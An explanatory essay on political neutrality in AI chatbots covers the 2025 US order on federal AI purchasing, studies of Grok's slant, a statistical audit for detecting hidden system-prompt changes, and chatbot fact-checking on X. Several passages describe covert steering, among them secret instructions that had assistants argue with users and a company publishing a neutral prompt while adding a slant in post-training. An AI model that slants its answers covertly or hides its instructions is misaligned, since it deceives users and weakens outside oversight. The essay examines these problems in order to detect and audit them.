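On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example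 of ideological dogma. It allows companies to meet the second principle partly by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final language adopted some of the changes industry groups had asked for and took effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That week, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

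The order is far narrower than the Chinese rules. It does not forbid companies to give the public particular answers, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. But companies often sell the government the same models they offer everyone else, so the requirements of such a large customer could change what the public reads. A company could avoid this by writing a separate system prompt for government users, but post-training a separate model for them would be expensive.

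Supporters of the order can point to a case it cites from early 2024, when Google's image generator produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex because Google had tuned it to show diverse people. Critics reply that the order is not neutral itself, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma, and that a company worried about losing contracts might soften accurate answers that officials dislike. The disclosure option reduces that risk by letting a company comply by showing how it instructs its model. Officials still have to decide what counts as an ideological judgement.

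### What counts as neutral

Researchers have tested Grok's politics in several ways, with very different results. In a study described by Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. *AI's Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems and written by one of the researchers, reports that the participants judged Grok the most left-wing. The Washington Post also found that Grok gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones.

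| Test | What it measured | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | How answers changed as xAI changed the prompt | More than half moved right, about a third moved left |
| Ratings by the public | How slanted the answers seemed to readers | Most left-wing of the models tested |
| The Washington Post | How often answers gave only one side | One-sided answers leaned left more often than right |
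| Convovo | Which candidate it chose when forced, with web search | Usually the Republican |

These results are consistent with each other. An answer can move to the right and still be left of centre, and a model that gives progressive answers about abortion may recommend a Republican when given a conservative voter guide. The tests also covered different versions of Grok, some with xAI's instructions for X and some without. But someone could easily pick one test and claim it proves that Grok leans left or right.

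In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) criticises the political quizzes that many earlier studies gave to AI systems. The quizzes may put the centre in the wrong place, and they force a model to choose from fixed options, which users rarely do. He instead combines four methods, one of which compares a model's wording with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. This is closer to normal use, but it still places neutrality somewhere between the two American parties. The same answer could seem far from neutral in Germany or India.

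People who disagree about neutrality often have different kinds of question in mind. Evidence can't settle whether abortion should be legal, so it is reasonable to expect a chatbot to present the main positions fairly. Giving both sides equal space on whether vaccines cause autism, however, would mislead people. Many political questions are partly about facts and partly about values. Someone who asks whether a higher minimum wage is a good idea needs to know the evidence on jobs, including where economists disagree, and also has to decide how much they care about low-paid workers compared with small businesses.

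Asking the public to rate slant avoids relying on the researchers' politics. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left, so the finding is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But ratings measure how slanted an answer seems to people. If the evidence on a question favours one party's position, an accurate answer will seem slanted to readers of both parties.

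A slant can also arise without anyone intending it. Gab, a right-wing social network, built a chatbot called Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also suggests that Grok may lean left because xAI trained it on much the same data as its competitors, or even on their output. The American order forbids only judgements that developers build in intentionally, so it might not apply to a slant like this. But developers who leave an inherited slant in place are also making a choice, and the slant affects users whether or not anyone intended it.

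### Why the known cases are a biased sample

In each of the Grok episodes of 2025, someone outside the company noticed the change within about a week, and often within hours. We know about these cases because people caught them, so they don't show that people usually catch such changes quickly.

The changes to Grok were easy to catch, partly because its replies on X are public and thousands of people could compare them. In May, it also brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. If the same instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa, most users would never have seen its effects, and those who did might have taken the answers for an honest mistake. The February instruction became public because Grok revealed it when asked for its reasoning, and most companies try to prevent their models from revealing their instructions.

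Suppose companies made five crude changes and twenty subtle ones, and outsiders noticed 80% of the crude changes but only 5% of the subtle ones. The public would hear about four crude changes and one subtle one, so manipulation would seem to be usually crude even though most of it was subtle.

We cannot tell from the known cases how many subtle changes there have been, and there may have been very few. A company takes a serious risk by slanting its answers, since employees may talk and customers may leave. The record is also unfair to xAI in that outsiders can find faults in Grok that they might not find in a competitor's product, because xAI publishes Grok's prompts and Grok posts its replies publicly.

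Users do not reliably notice a subtle slant, so someone has to look for it systematically. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose assistant had secret instructions to argue with them trusted it as much as other participants trusted theirs.

### Comparing a model's answers over time

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose a way to do this without any access to the company's systems. An auditor chooses questions on a sensitive subject, such as religion or immigration, and asks the chatbot each question several times to see how much its answers vary by chance. Some time later, the auditor asks the same questions again. The rest is statistics:

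1. A separate program converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The auditor averages the lists for the old answers, does the same for the new ones, and calculates how similar the two averages are.
3. For each question, the auditor mixes the old and new answers together, divides them at random into two groups, and calculates the similarity again. A computer repeats this many times.
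4. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions are at least as dissimilar as the real one, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

Kröger and Barkett tested the method by changing models' system prompts. In one experiment, they told models to hold a particular religious belief. In a harder one, they told models to believe a conspiracy theory and let it guide their answers without mentioning it, then asked only general political questions. They also wrote a version of Grok 4's real, much longer system prompt with a conservative Christian slant. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. Across all experiments, the method missed 10 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 cases where nothing had changed.

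The method detects changes in answers, but not whether they have become more slanted. Even correcting a typing error in a system prompt can set it off. An auditor would still have to read the answers and judge them, which brings back the dispute about neutrality. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who checks 20 subjects every week should also expect about one false alarm a week even if the company changes nothing.

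Real products change for many innocent reasons. Companies release new models every few months, and a chatbot with web search will answer differently when the news changes. The experiments held the model fixed and altered only the system prompt, so they don't show how well the method would distinguish a deliberate slant from these other changes. The method would also miss a slant that was already there when the auditor first asked, or one that appears only for certain users.

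Despite these limits, regular recordings would be valuable, because nobody can go back and collect old answers. If someone had saved Grok's answers about Musk every day in early 2025, researchers could tell when they softened and whether the change was sudden.

### What published prompts reveal

Because xAI published Grok's system prompts, The Verge could report the new instructions within days in July 2025, and The New York Times could recreate older versions of Grok and show what each change had done. Anthropic also publishes system prompts for Claude.

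But the published prompts did not show several of the problems described above. xAI blamed the "MechaHitler" posts on old instructions that entered through other code. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions without being instructed to. GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats even without web search, which suggests that it had learned the preference in training. A company that wanted to slant its chatbot discreetly could publish a neutral prompt and add the slant in post-training, by rewarding the model for answers that favour one side.

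Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Kröger and Barkett adapted their method from a technique for determining whether a service is running a particular system prompt. An outsider could run the published prompt on the same model and compare the answers with the public product's. A difference would show that something else was affecting the answers, but not what. This works only if the company sells access to the same model without hidden additions, and Convovo's discovery of the extra tokens puts that in doubt for Grok.

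### Developers' promises of honesty

Some companies have published broader accounts of how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, which it uses to train the model. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to lie or create false impressions, even to be polite, and to express no more confidence than the evidence supports. On political subjects, it asks Claude to be accurate and even-handed and, by default, not to volunteer its opinions. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

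In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and transparency, as well as human agency. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Anthropic had similarly replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways.

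This may well produce better answers, since no list of rules can anticipate every question. But it makes the promises harder to check. An outsider can easily test whether a chatbot follows a rule never to recommend a candidate, while reasonable people will disagree about whether it showed good judgement in describing a dispute about immigration.

Outsiders can still test parts of these commitments. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of even-handedness that gives a model pairs of opposing requests, such as essays for and against a policy, and compares the quality of the responses. Anthropic's models scored 94% and 95%, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The company used Claude to grade the answers, but released the questions and grading instructions so others could repeat the test with a different grader. The test measures whether a model helps both sides equally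 well, so a model could pass while giving both sides the same false statistics.

Honesty is easier to check where facts are clear. If a company promises accurate answers in a document and its chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline, anyone can show that the company broke that promise. Showing why is much harder, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the company trained the model badly, ignored the document or wanted the error. To find the cause, an independent auditor would need the company's post-training examples and rewards, and its records of who changed the system prompt and when. The companies behind the most popular chatbots do not publish these.

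## Records of shared fact-finding: disputes on X and forecasts on Metaculus

Unlike chatbot companies' post-training records, Grok's replies on X are public. Researchers can read people's questions and Grok's answers, and compare its verdicts with those of another chatbot or of human fact-checkers. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events, keeps a history of its users' combined forecasts, so researchers can look for a change after ChatGPT became available.

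### Who asks the chatbots on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counts 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

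Fact-checking may account for more than 7.6% of what people want from Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges in many languages from March to May 2025 and used a language model to sort them by purpose. The model classed 17.8% as attempts to verify claims and another 36.6% as requests for information. In the sample, 76.8% of users had asked Grok only one question, though some would have asked others that were not sampled.

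People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users were more likely to be Democrats. X's overall user base, which may be more Republican, would not explain this difference between the two chatbots.

Renault and colleagues also found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and that both chatbots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people found the same difference in accuracy ratings. The chatbots' ratings don't represent all posts on X, because users chose which ones to ask about. But they suggest that Republicans who preferred Grok were not simply getting answers that favoured their side.

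### How often the verdicts matched

When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases they strongly disagreed, with one rating the post true and the other false. The remaining third fell in between, presumably because at least one chatbot gave a less definite rating. If each claim is either true or false, one chatbot must be wrong whenever they strongly disagree, so on average the chatbots were wrong at least 6.8% of the time.

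Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers matched each other only 64.0% of the time, so many of the posts must have been hard to rate, or the rating scale left room for careful people to differ. Both chatbots did significantly worse than the human benchmark, but 100 posts are too few to measure the gap precisely.

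The versions of Grok that xAI sells to developers did better. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. So part of the shortfall on X probably came from how xAI set up the bot there, such as the time it had to search or its instructions, which xAI changed several times that year.

Grok does worst when a story is new. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that it gave confident but false answers about US strikes on Iran, the killing of Alex Pretti and the attack at Bondi Beach. Mantzarlis advises against trusting it on fast-moving news, but accepts that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong across many posts. Tens of thousands of people a day were still asking it for fact-checks in March 2026.

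Those requests can be useful even when the answers are bad. When many people ask about the same post, that is a sign it contains a viral rumour or a claim worth investigating, so Indicator built a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests. Journalists can use it to see what people are unsure about while a rumour is still spreading.

### Grok and Community Notes

X already had a collective system for checking posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections, and X displays a correction only after contributors who usually rate notes differently have agreed that it is helpful. This makes the system slow. Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, while Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually received a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before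 the note appeared.

Volunteers wrote Community Notes on only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about, and only 18.8% of those notes became visible. Grok's reply may therefore have been the only check that many users saw on these posts.

A note appears to everyone who reads the post, whereas the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. One wrong reply therefore misleads few people directly, but the error can reach more people if Grok repeats it to many others who ask or if users copy it into their own posts.

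Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used activity on Community Notes in the three months before Grok's launch on X to project activity for the next three months. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a large fall in proposed notes and suspect that people are using chatbots instead, but they do not claim to have shown it. Indicator says that Community Notes was already in gentle decline by early 2026, so Grok may not be the only cause.

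Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts and found that those that attracted more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a note request or a helpful note, after controlling for the posts' popularity and subject. This doesn't rule out substitution, because volunteers who lose interest may write fewer notes about everything. If substitution is happening, a fast check controlled by a single company is replacing a slow one on X that requires agreement between people who usually disagree.

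### What the verdicts did to people's beliefs

The records from X do not show whether anyone believed the replies, so Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity.

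In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT lost influence only after researchers told people that it favoured the other party. Grok's name alone was apparently enough to reduce its influence. People may have been reacting to Elon Musk's politics, news about Grok's altered prompts, or both.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two politically slanted fact-checking chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology. The other could search only right-leaning sites and was instructed to reflect a right-leaning ideology. Both had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

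The two experiments had 705 participants in total. Each person rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with a chatbot, and rated them again. In the first experiment, everyone discussed four headlines with each of the two chatbots. In the second, people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. Participants were not told that the chatbots were liberal or conservative, but they saw a list of the outlets each one used, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and most recognised the slant.

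| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots assigned | Change in trust, one chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbot's wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines about as much as its correct verdicts raised it. Wrong verdicts raised trust in false headlines by less, perhaps because those headlines were less plausible to begin with. In the first experiment, people trusted a true headline less even when the chatbot only said it could not verify it, but the second experiment did not replicate this result.

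He and colleagues did not assign the wrong verdicts at random. A chatbot is more likely to be wrong when the available evidence is misleading. Participants could read that evidence too, so some might have reached the same wrong conclusion on their own. The experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot.

These results are encouraging about accurate chatbots. Leaving out the "unverifiable" verdicts, the first experiment's figures imply that a chatbot would raise average trust in true headlines if it judged slightly more than half of them correctly. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. But each chatbot gave highly consistent verdicts when different people asked about the same headline, so a mistake about a headline would have reached nearly everyone who used that chatbot to check it. In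 the jury theorem, this kind of repeated error can lead a majority to the wrong answer.

The chatbots' perceived politics made little difference. After a correct verdict, people trusted false headlines less whether or not they thought the chatbot shared their politics. The main exception came in the first experiment, with true headlines that suited the other side. A chatbot that seemed politically distant raised people's trust in these headlines less than one that seemed more moderate.

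These results may differ from the split over Grok because He and colleagues' two chatbots had no famous owner and cited the same kinds of independent fact-checkers. The experiments show that people will accept a fact-check from a source with a different slant, but not how they would respond to a chatbot that had become a symbol of the other party or one that lied for its own side.

An older experiment had a much less encouraging result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but only three of the 20 true ones as true. It labeled four true headlines as false and gave uncertain answers about the other 13.

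DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve discernment, with an estimated change of −4.5 percentage points (interval −10.0 to +0.9). Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT reduced belief in true headlines it called false by 12.8 points and increased belief in false headlines it was unsure about by 9.1 points, though the last figure comes from only two headlines.

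He and colleagues attribute the different results partly to ChatGPT 3.5's lack of web search and partly to their own use of recent headlines and of live conversations instead of screenshots. The older result now applies mainly to chatbots that cannot look up the news. But in both studies, people became less willing to accept a true headline after the AI labeled it false.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

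Asking a second chatbot helps people catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't repeat them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

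Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As companies improve their chatbots, the chatbots may make fewer mistakes but share more of them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

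Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models share errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. Mistakes in an answer key could also make errors look shared, since models that all gave the correct answer would be marked wrong together. The important question for the public is whether models share more errors than people do.

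*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared panels of AI models with panels of people. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On this and two similar tasks, Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most human annotators gave. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing answers at random from the annotators' combined results, which would hide any tendency of particular people to make the same errors.

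All nine models agreed on about a third of the items in the main task, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

When models disagree, choosing the majority answer may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would not have known which.

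This may be consistent with Grok and Perplexity agreeing on barely half of the posts they both rated, because the studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at wrong answers to fixed questions, while Renault and colleagues counted every rating of posts that were often new and disputed. Chatbots on X also have different instructions and may find different pages when they search, which can lead them to different answers about recent news even if shared training leads them to make similar mistakes on general knowledge.

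### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Spiro used Metaculus to study whether AI models share errors and whether people adopt them, the two steps by which AI could make people err together. For the first step, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77.

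By the formula for the effective number of independent opinions, the three models are worth

3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3/2.54 ≈ 1.2

independent sources. Spiro gives a slightly higher figure of about 1.3, but either way a user would gain little by averaging the three.

The correlation probably overstates how many misconceptions the models share. Suppose two people separately say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Whichever way it lands, both will be off by 50 points in the same direction, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither has misunderstood anything. Some of the models' 0.77 correlation similarly reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research, but does not report the correlation between individual Metaculus users on these questions. Better evidence of a shared mistake is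 that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

To find out whether people had adopted the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last group forecast before November 1, 2022, with the first after February 1, 2023. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions. But they also moved towards the eventual outcome, as forecasts should when people learn more, and the models' predictions tended to lie in the same direction.

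After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the group had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with an interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. If the group had started at 40% and the models at 70%, that would be a shift of 0.7 percentage points, or about 2 points at the top of the interval. Because the interval includes zero, Spiro found no detectable influence. But if the true effect was as large as the estimate, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro calculated that a study would need about 500 questions to detect it reliably.

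The interval makes it unlikely that forecasters simply copied answers like these. But the models are dated, and the comparison ends too early to show much about how forecasters use chatbots now. In February 2023, ChatGPT was about two months old, and none of the three models Spiro tested had come out, so Metaculus users could not have consulted them. The study used the models' forecasts as a stand-in for what an earlier chatbot might have said.

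Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to the models. Spiro scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The group scored 0.084, and the best of the three models scored 0.161. People who forecast as a hobby are probably more careful than someone checking a rumour on a phone. A group forecast based on a median also barely moves if a few members copy a chatbot.

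Forecasters have more reason to listen to newer models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) report in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that the best AI forecasting systems are approaching the accuracy of the most skilled humans. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok ranked only third in accuracy among the five models tested, but removing it from the best combination of models reduced accuracy more than removing any other model, because its forecasts were different. Similar forecasts don't necessarily mean that models share errors, since good forecasters should often agree.

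AI advice can also improve people's forecasts. The survey article *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made human forecasters more accurate, even when researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research in which trading in companies that are hard to assess became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which hints that investors are acting alike. But they may all buy the same share because they have learned something true about it.

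Spiro also raises the possibility that models mostly repeat errors people already make. Metaculus users' forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch tended to be too optimistic or pessimistic on the same subjects as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five subjects, so it could be a coincidence. If models do mostly repeat human errors, chatbots may mislead the public mainly by confirming mistakes people already make, which they might otherwise have corrected by talking to someone who disagreed.

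### One misled public or two rival ones

AI could damage shared fact-finding in two ways. Most people could accept the same wrong answer, either because they use the same chatbot or because different chatbots share the error. Or each political side could use its own chatbot and get its own version of the facts.

The jury theorem shows how the second situation can protect against the first. In the worked example, 20% of people deferred to a source that was right 90% of the time, and the majority was wrong about 10% of the time. If instead 10% defer to one chatbot and 10% to an equally accurate rival, the majority goes wrong only when both chatbots do. This would happen 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 4.5% of the time (0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9) if their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli found on average.

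But the theorem is only about what the majority believes. People also have to settle disputes with each other, which is harder if each side trusts a source that says the other is wrong.

| Record | One public misled together | Rival publics |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors (Kim and colleagues, Kohli) | Makes it more likely, even if people use different chatbots | Makes it less likely, since rival chatbots may give the same wrong answer |
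| Metaculus forecasts (Spiro) | No detectable effect, but a weak test | Not tested |
| Verdicts on X (Renault and colleagues) | Less likely where chatbots disagree | Opposite verdicts on 13.6% of posts |
| Who uses which chatbot on X (Renault and colleagues) | Less likely if people are divided among chatbots | More likely, since users sort by party |
| Changes in trust (He and colleagues) | More likely, since wrong verdicts also lower trust in true headlines | Less likely, since people accept correction from a chatbot with a different slant |
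| Newer forecasts (Aitchison and colleagues) | More likely among users of the three similar models | Possible for Grok, whose forecasts differ more |

The best evidence for rival publics is that people choose chatbots partly by politics. In a study by He and colleagues, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. At those rates, a randomly chosen liberal and conservative would each use their own side's chatbot 57% of the time and would use the same chatbot 39% of the time, so the sorting is substantial but far from complete. Participants also had no neutral option, and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot.

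Outside X, most people seem to use the same chatbot. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) quotes an estimate by the analytics company StatCounter that one provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Grok and Perplexity are among the products that share the rest, so the partisan pattern on X may apply to only a small part of the public. An error in the dominant chatbot would reach people in every party.

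Both outcomes could occur at once, on different questions. Several chatbots might get an obscure voting deadline wrong because they relied on the same outdated page, and few people have a political reason to prefer one answer. But people may choose their chatbot with claims about a president in mind, and its owner may have a stake in how it answers.
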